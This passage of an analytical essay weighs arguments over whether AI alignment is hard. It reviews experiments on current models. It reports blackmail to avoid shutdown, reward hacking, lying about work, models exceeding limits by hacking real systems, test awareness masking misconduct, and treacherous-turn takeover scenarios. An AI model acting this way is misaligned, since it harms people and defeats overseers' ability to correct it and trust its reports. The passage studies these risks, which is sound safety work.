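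The experiment is a harsh test of Barnett's proposal, because GPT-2 could barely follow an argument and his chain starts with competent human judges. But it does show that links in the chain can fail. Greenblatt thought a chain might work if every model in it was aligned and capable enough to reason carefully about what people would want if they knew more. He did not think GPT-4 met that standard, and he doubted the method would work even if the models did meet it. Models in late 2026 reason far better than GPT-4, so developers are closer to having the capability he described, but the alignment is harder to assume because the chain is meant to produce it.

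Small failures could also add up. If each step had an independent 95 per cent chance of preserving good aims, ten steps would have about a 60 per cent chance (0.95^10) of preserving them. The true figure could be higher if later models corrected earlier mistakes, or lower if a flawed judge passed on its flaws and then approved them.

The crossword comparison holds best when the answer can be checked directly. A computer program can be tested, for example, although an AI can sometimes cheat on the tests. It is much harder to judge advice whose consequences take ten years to appear, or a report on events that only the AI observed. Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment research is also hard to judge. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, they write that humans "simply can't tell" which proposed solutions to the alignment problem are right. They expect a real solution to require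 a deep understanding of intelligence, on which scientists have made little progress in seventy years.

*IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence*, a critical review of the book, suggests that Yudkowsky and Soares are still using a framework they developed for an older kind of AI. Barnett's plan needs judges who can tell good actions from bad ones, which is easier than developing a grand theory of intelligence, and it does not obviously need such a theory. But the difficulty that Yudkowsky and Soares describe returns once an AI's actions include designing its successor's training. Someone then has to judge whether the design will work, and a person who could not have written it may be unable to tell a sound design from a subtly faulty one.

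### Evolution and gradient descent

The birth-control comparison works only if training an AI resembles evolution in the relevant way. The founders of Mechanize deny that it does, following the researcher Quintin Pope. He argued in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that evolution shaped human learning indirectly and messily, through the genome, whereas AI developers train the whole system and can penalise whatever they dislike.

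Developers train models by *gradient descent*. Write θ for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and *L*(θ) for the loss, a measure of how bad its outputs are. Each step of training replaces θ with

θ − η∇*L*(θ)

Here ∇*L*(θ) lists how much the loss would rise if each parameter were slightly larger, and η is a small number that sets the step size. Each step moves every parameter a little in the direction that improves the outputs, and training repeats this a huge number of times.

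Natural selection cannot directly adjust the connections in a brain. It can change only genes, which contain far less information than a brain does and nothing of what a person learns during life. Barnett and colleagues compare evolution to training one algorithm that then trains a neural network. They find it unsurprising that the network picks up quirks nobody could have foreseen from the goal set for the first algorithm, but they think this is weak evidence about a network that developers train directly. They consider a child's upbringing a closer parallel, because learning also directly changes the connections that produce behaviour, and they conclude that "you do get what you train for." For example, a child who grows up where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably come to think so too.

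In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept the difference between genes and parameters but draw the opposite conclusion. Natural selection, they explain, had to fit the instructions for building a human into some 750 megabytes of DNA, much of it junk. That left no room for a complete guide to when lying is safe. Our ancestors had to look like good friends, and the most compact way to achieve that was to make them really be good friends. Gradient descent can store enormous numbers of conversational patterns in a model's parameters, so it can produce the appearance of friendship without the substance. They compare a language model to someone locked in a box and made to predict the conversations of aliens. That person could learn what the aliens say when drunk without getting drunk.

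Both sides therefore start from the same fact, and neither has a measurement that would show which conclusion follows. The point by Yudkowsky and Soares also complicates their own position. If training can store good behaviour as a mass of separate patterns, the result may be an AI with no overall hidden goal. They guess that the models of 2024 were mostly huge collections of fairly shallow patterns, with some deeper structure. Such a model might be unreliable, but it would be bad at carrying out a hidden plan. Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect later AIs to stay shallow.

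The founders' argument has a weakness too. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter, but only according to its effect on the loss. If two sets of parameters produce the same outputs in training, one from honest motives and the other from calculation, the loss is the same for both. Adjusting every parameter doesn't help developers much if they don't know what the parameters mean. A reader who replied to Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum added that the loss function and update rule are short enough to fit easily into DNA, and that developers choose a loss function by feel and see what works. Developers have more control than this suggests, because they also choose the training data, which contains far more detail than the loss function. But nobody can read all of that data or foresee what a model will learn from it.

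Some examples from human upbringing also count against this optimism. In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, a dialogue with Scott Alexander, Yudkowsky recalled that the Soviet Union tried to raise a new kind of human being on the theory that people have no innate instincts, and failed. S.K. observes that societies which condemn sex outside marriage have never stopped it. These cases show that people can absorb a rule and still break it when an instinct is stronger. But those instincts came from evolution. An AI starts without any, so it may be easier to shape than a child, but it also lacks whatever inborn sympathy makes most children's upbringing succeed.

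Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, prefers to compare training with animal breeding. He thinks that if careful breeders selected humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, they would quite likely succeed across the present range of human behaviour. The process might eventually break down, but only far beyond current human abilities. Like breeders, and unlike evolution, AI developers choose what they reward. The comparison still leaves room for failure in AIs much more capable than people.

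### Would human-like AI be safe?

Yudkowsky and Soares list cases in which models have lied, cheated or encouraged delusions, and attribute this behaviour to alien drives. Barnett and colleagues call the same behaviour rare and "distinctly human". They add that Yudkowsky and Soares appear to favour raising human intelligence. They argue that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should also accept superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to humans.

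This may be less comforting than it sounds. A second reader on the Effective Altruism Forum remarked that a single superintelligent human could also cause a disaster, just by having preferences that other people do not share. S.K. argues that if AIs have human drives, aligning them could be as hard as keeping Germans from embracing Nazism. S.K. also doubts that enhanced humans and AIs are comparable. One brilliant person could not wipe out humanity and then run a civilisation alone, and a group of them would have to agree with each other and would still have most human instincts. AIs might coordinate far more easily.

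Joe Carlsmith takes a position between the two camps in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* He notes that image-recognition models classify pictures in somewhat inhuman ways, and that certain doctored images can fool them but would never fool a person. These models can still be reliable enough for practical use, and AIs with alien motives might be too. He is more hopeful about this than Yudkowsky and Soares. But he considers it extremely dangerous to depend on smarter-than-human AIs with strange drives to turn down opportunities for power. If developers have to do this with early systems, he thinks they should aim to move to a different arrangement quickly.

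### Can anyone test the case for disaster?

The founders' most general complaint, reflected in their title, is about whether Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is *falsifiable*, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. Barnett and colleagues write that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models, or that AI with today's grasp of language would be easy to make friendly, and then declared each new finding compatible with what they had always believed. If the theory has consequences only for future superintelligences, the founders call it "functionally unfalsifiable" and liken it to theology. Barnett had complained earlier that MIRI's researchers rarely make new predictions about what will happen before the disaster they expect. He put the chance of human extinction from AI this century below 20 per cent, and understood several people at MIRI to put it above 80 per cent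 unless the world paused AI development.

Someone could test the thesis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by building a superintelligence with current methods and seeing whether people survive, so the charge that it is untestable is wrong if taken literally. But that test would be the first critical try, the first occasion on which an AI could seize power if it chose to, and nobody could correct a failure afterwards. The theory lacks a *safe* test, partly because of its subject matter. For example, a treacherous turn makes sense only for an AI strong enough to win. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that logical reasoning about such systems is legitimate evidence even when experiments are impossible. Being hard to test also doesn't make a theory false.

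Defenders of MIRI also reply that falsifiability is a relation between theories. Suppose one person believes that present models are friendly and that superintelligence will be too, while another believes that present models merely look friendly and that superintelligence will kill everyone. Both expect friendly chatbots this year, so seeing them supports both views equally and doesn't test either against the other. This reply is correct as far as it goes, so nobody can win the argument merely by calling the other side unfalsifiable.

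But the symmetry holds only where the two sides expect the same things. Suppose an optimist gives a 95 per cent chance that the next generation of models will follow instructions better than the last, and a pessimist, whose theory allows for either outcome, gives 50 per cent. If the models do improve, the odds shift towards the optimist by a factor of 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. A theory that fits every outcome gains less support from each of them. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the bad behaviour of current models is what one would expect if AIs had alien drives. By Bayes' rule, if such behaviour raises their confidence, its absence should have lowered it. Likewise, Barnett and colleagues count everyday good conduct in their favour, so they cannot treat bad conduct as irrelevant on the grounds that it looks human.

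Yudkowsky has also argued that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. For example, we can predict that Stockfish, a powerful chess program, will beat a human even though we can't predict its individual moves. Barnett agrees that this is true of some endpoints but denies that it is true of AI. He argues that chess has two players, only one can win, and the program is certainly designed to win, but people disagree about whether humans and AIs will be in that kind of contest.

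The record of what each side predicted in advance is mixed. Yudkowsky and his colleagues were early to say that machine intelligence would be enormously powerful. One reader summarises a 2007 essay of his as suggesting that an AI could earn money, charm people over the internet and prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. But those predictions concern ability, and the optimists at Mechanize also expect AI to become very capable. MIRI did worse at predicting how AI would get there. Its researchers did not expect fluent language so early, and their best-known illustrations featured machines that followed orders far too literally.

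MIRI also does not deserve all the credit for foreseeing *reward hacking*, in which a system scores well by exploiting a flaw in its training signal instead of doing the intended task. A comment under the founders' essay traces the problem to older research, including a 1998 paper on a simulated bicycle. The learning program received a reward for riding towards a goal but no penalty for riding away from it, so it learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius.

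In 2023 Barnett offered to bet that AI would soon distinguish good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as people do. He also did not expect near-future systems to fail badly at tasks like filling the cauldron. Both forecasts were about judgement and obedience in ordinary use, where he has a better record than his opponents, but neither concerned what an AI would do if it had a chance to take control. He had also expressly declined to say that GPT-4 cared about human values.

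Rejecting the book's near-certainty also does not show that alignment is tractable by default. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that takeover is plausible but argues that Yudkowsky's estimate of more than 98 per cent does not withstand scrutiny. A person could agree with every criticism in the founders' essay and still put the danger at 10 or 20 per cent, a level of risk few people would accept when flying.

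The two sides disagree even about where to look for further evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares want to see how AIs behave in "strange and high-pressure environments", and they point to *jailbreaks*, contrived inputs that make a model break its own rules. Barnett and colleagues reply that such inputs are weak evidence, since there is no reason to expect future AIs to work in environments designed to make them fail. That is a fair objection to the more bizarre jailbreaks. But a real opportunity to seize power would also be highly unusual, and with AIs at work throughout the economy, one of them could come across such an opportunity without anyone having contrived it.

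## What experiments on current models show

Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence from existing systems in the online supplement to their book, which lists six kinds of misbehaviour that they say alien drives would explain. Claude Opus 4, a model made by Anthropic, resorted to blackmail, schemed, wrote worms (programs that copy themselves from computer to computer) and left itself messages. In a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic constructed, several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, became wildly antisemitic and called itself "MechaHitler". ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update. Lastly, chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis or suicide.

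Barnett and colleagues think every item on this list fits a "human drives" theory better. They point out that Hitler was a real person, so a chatbot that talks like him is copying something human. They add that most chatbots are not antisemitic, just as most people are not. They don't deny that such faults do harm. They think the most plausible future risks are those with precedents in existing systems, such as sycophancy and reward hacking, but that these fall far short of showing that AI will kill everyone.

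Experiments might show that developers can make current models behave well, that good behaviour carries over to situations unlike those in training, or that stronger models will behave well too. The founders' case depends on all three claims, and evidence for one may provide little support for the others.

### Human-like, alien or harmless

Calling a behaviour "human-like" or "alien" describes where it comes from, not whether it is harmful. Barnett and colleagues accept that the six behaviours are harmful, so their reply works only if a human origin is reassuring.

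If a model misbehaves because it is imitating characters from human writing, giving it another character to play should change its behavior much more than if it has a drive that underlies all its characters. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test at Anthropic, reported in *Teaching Claude Why*. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 a fictional scenario in which an AI could sabotage cancer research, and varied the AI's name. The model misbehaved significantly more often under randomly chosen names than under the name Claude, although the rate was still quite high for Claude. The researchers suspect that the model took the scenario for the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had read about AIs, much of it science fiction.

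This result is better evidence for imitation than for alien drives. But the model seems to have been imitating people's idea of a dangerous machine, which isn't a human motive even though humans came up with it. Other items on the list can be explained without either theory. Training rewards cheating on coding tasks when the tests are flawed, and flattery when users prefer it. A chatbot that encourages somebody's delusions may have no aim beyond continuing the conversation.

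The failures also vary considerably in character. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used for monitoring AI, and coached whistleblowers. It is easier to think of a well-meaning reason for coaching a whistleblower than for falsifying monitoring labels.

In summer 2026, Anthropic disclosed serious incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to lapses in operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Both faults are also common among employees, who may persuade themselves that a rule does not apply today, but few employees can break into other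 organisations' networks.

The incidents also show that "rare" depends on what one counts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four break-ins that happened during tests. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, with Claude reviewing the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no other case as severe. Four cases in 481 million is about one in 120 million, but all four occurred in tests built by the same outside partner.

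The rate was very different in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, or 21 per cent, and its actions affected real people and organisations. In these tests, as in the four break-ins, the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases.

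Most of the 481 million transcripts gave the model no opportunity to break into anything, so they understate how often models would misbehave when in a position to do harm. AISI's 43 runs all involved hacking, so they overstate how often models would misbehave in everyday work. The rate among models that have a real opportunity to misbehave matters more for the risk of takeover than the rate among all conversations.

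If AIs carry out a billion tasks a day and do something harmful in one out of a million, they will commit a thousand harmful acts a day. Society copes with many kinds of harm at that rate. One rogue copy of a model could not seize control while millions of others refused to help, but if the copies share a fault and meet the same conditions, they may not refuse. Soares seems to agree that the present episodes are not dangerous in themselves. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he said they "can be kind of cute" for now, and that an AI that tries to escape in a laboratory is not close to succeeding. He regards these episodes as warning signs of drives that would matter in a much more intelligent system.

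### The blackmail scenarios

The best-known example, Opus 4's blackmail, comes from fictional scenarios that Anthropic published in 2025. In one of them, an AI agent handles a company's email and has instructions to serve American interests. It learns from the emails that Kyle, who has authority over the system, is having an affair and is about to wipe it. The agent can accept the decision, object to it, or threaten to reveal the affair. Models that chose blackmail often wrote out their reasons. Kutasov and colleagues reproduce one example, in which the model acknowledged that its plan could count as blackmail but reasoned that shutting it down would stop it from serving its main goal.

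Models from across the industry sometimes took such actions. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the later research, puts Opus 4's blackmail rate at up to 96 per cent. That rate comes from one carefully arranged scenario, in which the designers supplied the goal, the threat and the compromising secret. It does not measure how often Opus 4 blackmailed anyone in use. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the purpose was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people".

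The scenarios, though vivid, show that a model which is pleasant in conversation may do something seriously wrong when it has a goal, has reason to expect shutdown and can prevent it. They used ordinary emails rather than the strange inputs that Barnett and colleagues dismiss as weak evidence. They do not show that the model pursued survival for its own sake, because its stated reasoning treated survival as a means to the goal in its instructions. The results are evidence against the claim that ordinary training had already made good behaviour generalise, at least for the models of early 2025.

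Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the blackmail: training might have rewarded such behaviour by mistake, some other part of training might have had a bad side effect, or safety training might have had a gap. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations with a user in which the model used no tools. That had been enough for a chatbot but not for an agent that reads mail and acts on it.

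The founders can take some encouragement from this diagnosis, since a developer that finds a gap can try to fill it. It also shows why millions of pleasant conversations are limited evidence of how a model will behave as an agent. The model did behave well in chat, but that behavior did not carry over when its job changed.

### When a narrow lesson spreads

Small additions to a model's training can change its conduct far more than anyone intended. The best-known example is *Emergent Misalignment*, by Betley and colleagues (2025), and *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes its design. Betley and colleagues took models that already behaved well and trained them further on answers containing code with security holes, a process known as *fine-tuning*. The models learned to write insecure code, as expected, but they also began to give toxic and otherwise harmful replies to general questions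 unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. Neither produced the wider change. So flawed code alone was not enough to cause it, and the apparent reason for writing the code mattered. A plausible explanation is that the models that did change had learned to play a programmer who secretly gives people unsafe code, and such a person is probably malicious in other ways.

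Both camps can find support in this result. Training the model to write insecure code also made it malicious more generally, which is awkward for the founders' slogan that "you do get what you train for." Yet the model behaved much as a reader of human stories would expect a saboteur to behave, so its malice hardly looks alien. Betley and colleagues also deliberately chose bad training data, so their experiment shows that training on one narrow kind of misconduct can lead to others, but not how often ordinary training teaches such misconduct.

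A developer could teach an AI bad behavior by accident. Mechanize's products reward an AI when a program judges its work a success, so any flaw in the grading may reward cheating. The damage would be limited if the AI learned only to exploit that flaw, but it could turn up almost anywhere if the AI learned a general tendency to cheat. Good behavior might spread in the same way, which offers some hope.

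### Teaching the reasons

Kutasov and colleagues tested models on three *honeypots*, scenarios in which an agent could commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of cases on average. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI did the right thing reduced the rate only to 15 per cent.

The researchers then produced new answers in which the AI also discussed its ethical obligations instead of merely passing up the temptation, and these worked much better. In the most efficient data, however, the user faced the dilemma instead of the AI, and the AI gave thoughtful advice on how to handle an ethically ambiguous situation. The table shows how the training data affected misconduct. A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one.

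| Training data | Tokens | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| AI resists similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| AI resists and explains its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| More examples with explanations | about 85 million | 1% |
| AI advises a user with a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data contained about a twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of temptations but worked equally well. Most of the improvement depended on the last stage of preparing the data, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. When Kutasov and colleagues left out that stage, misconduct rose to 19 per cent.

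In another set of experiments, researchers trained models on documents about the constitution and on invented stories about admirable AIs. Most of the stories had nothing to do with blackmail, and many described ordinary but difficult conversations. Training on a large, well-made set of this material reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. The benefit lasted through a further round of *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries things and receives rewards for good results. This matters because developers increasingly use reinforcement learning to make models more capable, and it could have weakened the effect of the earlier training.

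These experiments are good evidence that developers can make current models behave better. They also support the claim that good behaviour generalises, because giving advice in a conversation differs from managing a mailbox while facing deletion. But both situations present a recognisable ethical dilemma, and a model that has learned to think carefully about dilemmas may do well in both. That training may not help a coding agent that finds an unprotected server during a long task, because the agent may never recognise an ethical question.

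Training models on the test scenarios themselves reduced misconduct in those scenarios but not on separate audits, so it could have hidden a problem without fixing it. Anthropic had trained two released models this way, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never committed blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models, which did not have this training.

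Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, found further evidence that fixes can work beyond the tests used to develop them. They had AI agents look for training methods that would reduce ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy and obedience to jailbreaks. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour on a single chip, and tried to improve the score. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used and in long simulated conversations. These methods outperformed those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. This is encouraging for the prospect of using AI to help align AI, but all ten faults already had public tests, which gave the agents clear targets and a way to measure progress.

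Other Anthropic researchers are less satisfied with how alignment training generalises. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that it often does so poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team studies how models work internally and has helped investigate their misconduct, including attacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

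The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that some kinds of training carried over to some new situations, but the most obvious kind did not. They explicitly did not claim that their methods would prevent reward hacking when training encourages it. By May 2026 Anthropic had applied the methods to every new production model since Opus 4.5, but Mythos 5 still overstepped its limits in AISI's test that summer. Better safety training had not removed the tendency to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The experiments suggest that good conduct can generalise, but not yet reliably enough for anyone to assume it will.

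### Are the rates falling?

Anthropic reports that Haiku 4.5 and all later Claude models have never committed blackmail in the blackmail scenarios, whereas Opus 4 did so in up to 96 per cent of runs. Haiku 4.5 had trained on similar scenarios, so its score is weak evidence of better character. Opus 4.5's score is stronger evidence because it had no such training.

An outside test also found less cheating. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports results from an unfinished benchmark that gives agents opportunities to take forbidden shortcuts. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, cheated in about 10 per cent of runs on average, compared with about 30 per cent for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 hardly cheated at all in most of the test environments, and for a while it seemed possible that Anthropic had solved simple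 reward hacking.

A closer look showed that in some runs that had first seemed to be grading errors, Fable 5.2 had lied about its work, claiming that its solution used slightly different numbers from the ones in the code. It also exploited flaws in the scoring system of an ordinary programming task. The tentative conclusion, after only a couple of days of work, was that Fable 5.2 lied, overclaimed and took advantage of weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5 did. The clear improvement was in avoiding obvious traps.

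Scores on a fixed set of tests cannot show whether models in general are getting safer. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on tests that somebody built. Developers know about the blackmail scenarios and have worked hard on them, but they cannot work as directly on a fault that no test has yet revealed.

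Anthropic raised its overall estimate of misalignment risk even though blackmail scores had fallen. Its *System Card* (2026), a safety report published on 1 September with Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, respectively), rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low. Anthropic said the summer's incidents had made it less certain. The model's results on Anthropic's standard tests of handling sensitive requests were mixed compared with Mythos 5. Some measured rates have fallen a long way, but models have not improved steadily on every measure from one generation to the next.

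### When a model recognises the test

Lower rates are also harder to interpret if models can detect that they are being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes an early example in which Lindsey's team at Anthropic used a technique called *steering* to weaken the internal signals in Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognising a test. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour rose from zero on the original tests to about 8 per cent when the team suppressed these signals. Steering is crude and can disturb other parts of a model's processing, so the true rate is not necessarily 8 per cent, though the original zero was clearly too low.

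A model's written reasoning does not always reveal awareness that it is being tested. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into written explanations. *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of may and june* reports that signs of test awareness exceeded 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and that on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned it. The tool also gave false alarms about 4 per cent of the time in ordinary use, so scores only slightly above 5 per cent are weak evidence of test awareness.

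Newer models appear to be more aware of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compares figures from Anthropic's safety reports. The company's investigators linked internal signs of test awareness to a real choice by the model in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness had changed the models' behaviour, or even whether the behaviour had become better or worse, so readers cannot correct the scores for it.

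A simple formula shows what they would need to know. Let *a* be the share of test cases in which the model's awareness shapes its choice. Let *p* be its rate of misconduct in those cases and *q* its rate in the rest. The test then measures

*m* = *a* × *p* + (1 − *a*) × *q*

If a model that is aware of being tested never misbehaves, so that *p* is 0, and awareness is equally common in easy and tempting cases, then raising *a* from 36 to 43 per cent multiplies the measured rate by 0.57/0.64, a fall of about 11 per cent. That is far too little to explain a fall from 30 to 10 per cent, like the one on the cheating benchmark. However, the second assumption is doubtful, because a model may recognise tests mainly by the suspicious temptations they contain. Its awareness would then be concentrated in the cases where it might otherwise have misbehaved, and a modest amount of awareness could hide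 most of the misbehaviour.

The cheating benchmark directly checked whether models cheat less when told they are being tested. In one environment, the tester added a line to the instructions saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1 even without the extra line, but the line also changed its behaviour much more.

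Models can also behave worse when they are tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied six models at OpenAI on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real use. The gaps were largest in the models that most often voiced a mistaken idea of what the test was about. For instance, an agent might think the test was about persistence when it was about whether the agent would respect a restriction.

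Hsu and Arnesen then varied the instructions. Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference. Telling them what the test measured substantially improved their scores if the description was correct and worsened them if it was not. This may also explain the result for Fable 5.2, since the model learned from the added line that the benchmark measured agent *behaviour*, a strong hint that cheating would count against it.

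Barnett and colleagues could fairly cite the OpenAI results, which show that bad test scores can make models look worse than they are in use. This supports their view that models behave well in everyday use and weakens alarming conclusions from artificial scenarios. But a model that does better when it knows what the examiners want shows that it can work out and produce the desired answer, which nobody disputes. To find out whether it would act well when no one was examining it, researchers need comparisons between tests and real work, like Hsu and Arnesen's. Even these rarely include opportunities to gain serious power.

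### From current models to stronger ones

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, called most current language models "pretty well aligned". Given a choice between what Claude 3 Opus would want on full reflection and what a typical human would want, Hubinger would probably choose the model. Yet Hubinger remained very worried about alignment in the future. Barnett could accept nearly all of this description of current models and still reject the worry, so the experiments leave much of their disagreement unresolved.

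Chen and colleagues offer a little evidence about larger systems. Their best training methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times the size of the one on which the AI agents had developed them. That increase is modest next to the thousandfold increases in computing power that Besiroglu associates with each broad new ability. The result also shows that a known remedy can work on a larger model with known faults, but not that researchers can predict what new faults the larger model will have. Kutasov and colleagues experimented mostly on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models. They saw improvements when the company used their methods in its production models, but had no systematic evidence of how the effect changes with scale.

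Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that severe misalignment throughout a model's behavior is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, partly because of the company's experience with earlier models and the results of its alignment tests. The report acknowledges that this reasoning could fail if a model's abilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale, or if test awareness is more common than the company believes. A run of well-behaved models is good evidence about the next one if tendencies change gradually, but it could not reveal a treacherous turn in advance, because that would be a sudden change.

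Stronger models are also becoming harder to monitor. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. His team is therefore concentrating on methods that inspect a model's internal activity. These methods have found awareness of being tested that the written reasoning left out, but they produce false alarms and nobody knows how much they miss. If they miss a fault, developers may learn of it only from the model's behavior in use.

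## Correcting AI through repeated deployment

Many modern technologies, including cars, planes and electric power, became much safer as people used them, saw what went wrong and changed the design of later versions. Barnett and colleagues think AI has followed the same course so far, and they expect it to continue. Between GPT-1 and GPT-5, OpenAI's language models became far easier to control and far better at following instructions. They argue that OpenAI achieved this by releasing its models, observing problems and patching them in later versions, not by discovering a solution to the alignment problem.

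Some of that improvement is a gain in ability, since GPT-1 could barely follow an instruction. Patching clearly contributed too, and the founders' opponents accept that it can improve ordinary products. But they doubt that it would work on an AI strong enough to defeat the people trying to correct it.

### The gap between before and after

Yudkowsky and Soares think the hardest part of aligning a superintelligence is crossing a gap between "before" and "after". Before the gap, the AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals. After it, the AI would succeed if it tried to kill everyone, so it must never try. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, and those ideas have to work after it on the first attempt.

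Barnett and colleagues question why anyone should expect such a sharp line. They imagine people using genetic engineering to make each generation smarter than the last. The final generation could easily defeat everyone else, but by then people would have lived alongside many moderately enhanced generations and had plenty of chances to change course. Their example of something in between is Microsoft, which nobody can switch off like a tool but which can't take over the world. They expect AIs to go through a similar stage, when they can resist control in some circumstances but not others, and developers to find and fix problems during it.

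This is a fair criticism of how Yudkowsky and Soares describe the gap, because their description combines the ability to resist correction with the ability to defeat everyone. An AI might gain the first long before the second. But Microsoft has stayed in the middle ground between them for decades, and governments can restrain it because it consists of people who mostly obey the law. An AI that kept improving would eventually leave the middle ground. How many corrections people could make would depend on how long that took. AI companies replace their models within months, whereas a human generation takes more than twenty years.

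Yudkowsky and Soares answer the point about slow progress with a story about people who try to enslave unfriendly dragons. In their story, it matters little how fast the dragons grow, because once mature they will "look at each other and nod and then roast you." The founders reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether how fast they grow affects how safe they can become. They add that real AIs have become safer through repeated adjustment.

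The dragon story is meant to show that control over a weak creature may not last once it is strong, so objecting that dragons don't exist misses its purpose. The founders' appeal to real AIs is more persuasive, although all the AIs they cite are still weak. Slow growth in AI capabilities would help if misaligned AIs sometimes attacked the people controlling them before they were strong enough to win, but it would help much less if they all waited until they were.

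### Why gradual progress does not remove the critical try

In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), Carlsmith connects the first critical try to a *decisive strategic advantage*, which an AI has if it could kill or disempower all humans if it tried. Until an AI has this advantage, people are safe even if its motives are bad, because it would fail. After that, their survival depends on what it chooses to do.

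Gradual progress can give people more warnings before AI is able to take over, but AI will still reach that point if it keeps getting stronger relative to everyone else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that seven successive versions of an AI would have a 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 per cent chance of succeeding at a takeover. If a misaligned AI tries as soon as it can, people face a 1 per cent chance of disaster and a 99 per cent chance of an unmistakable warning. If it waits until it is more likely to win than to lose, then with the same gradual progress people see six well-behaved versions before facing a 64 per cent chance of disaster.

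Waiting is risky for the AI too, because developers may replace it with a successor that has different aims. This gives some misaligned AIs a reason to act early, which is stronger when progress is slower. So gradual progress helps, but how much depends on how patient misaligned AIs would be.

A critical try also need not be fatal. Carlsmith points out that drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try, because if the water were poisoned, the drinker could not learn from the mistake. Hardly anyone worries, since poison is so unlikely. People have also got difficult things such as the moon landing right the first time, by practising in less dangerous conditions that were similar enough to teach them what they needed. An AI with a decisive advantage might be safe because training rarely produces hidden motives, even if its developers could not prove this beforehand. Carlsmith adds that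 going ahead with a substantial chance of being wrong would still be extremely frightening.

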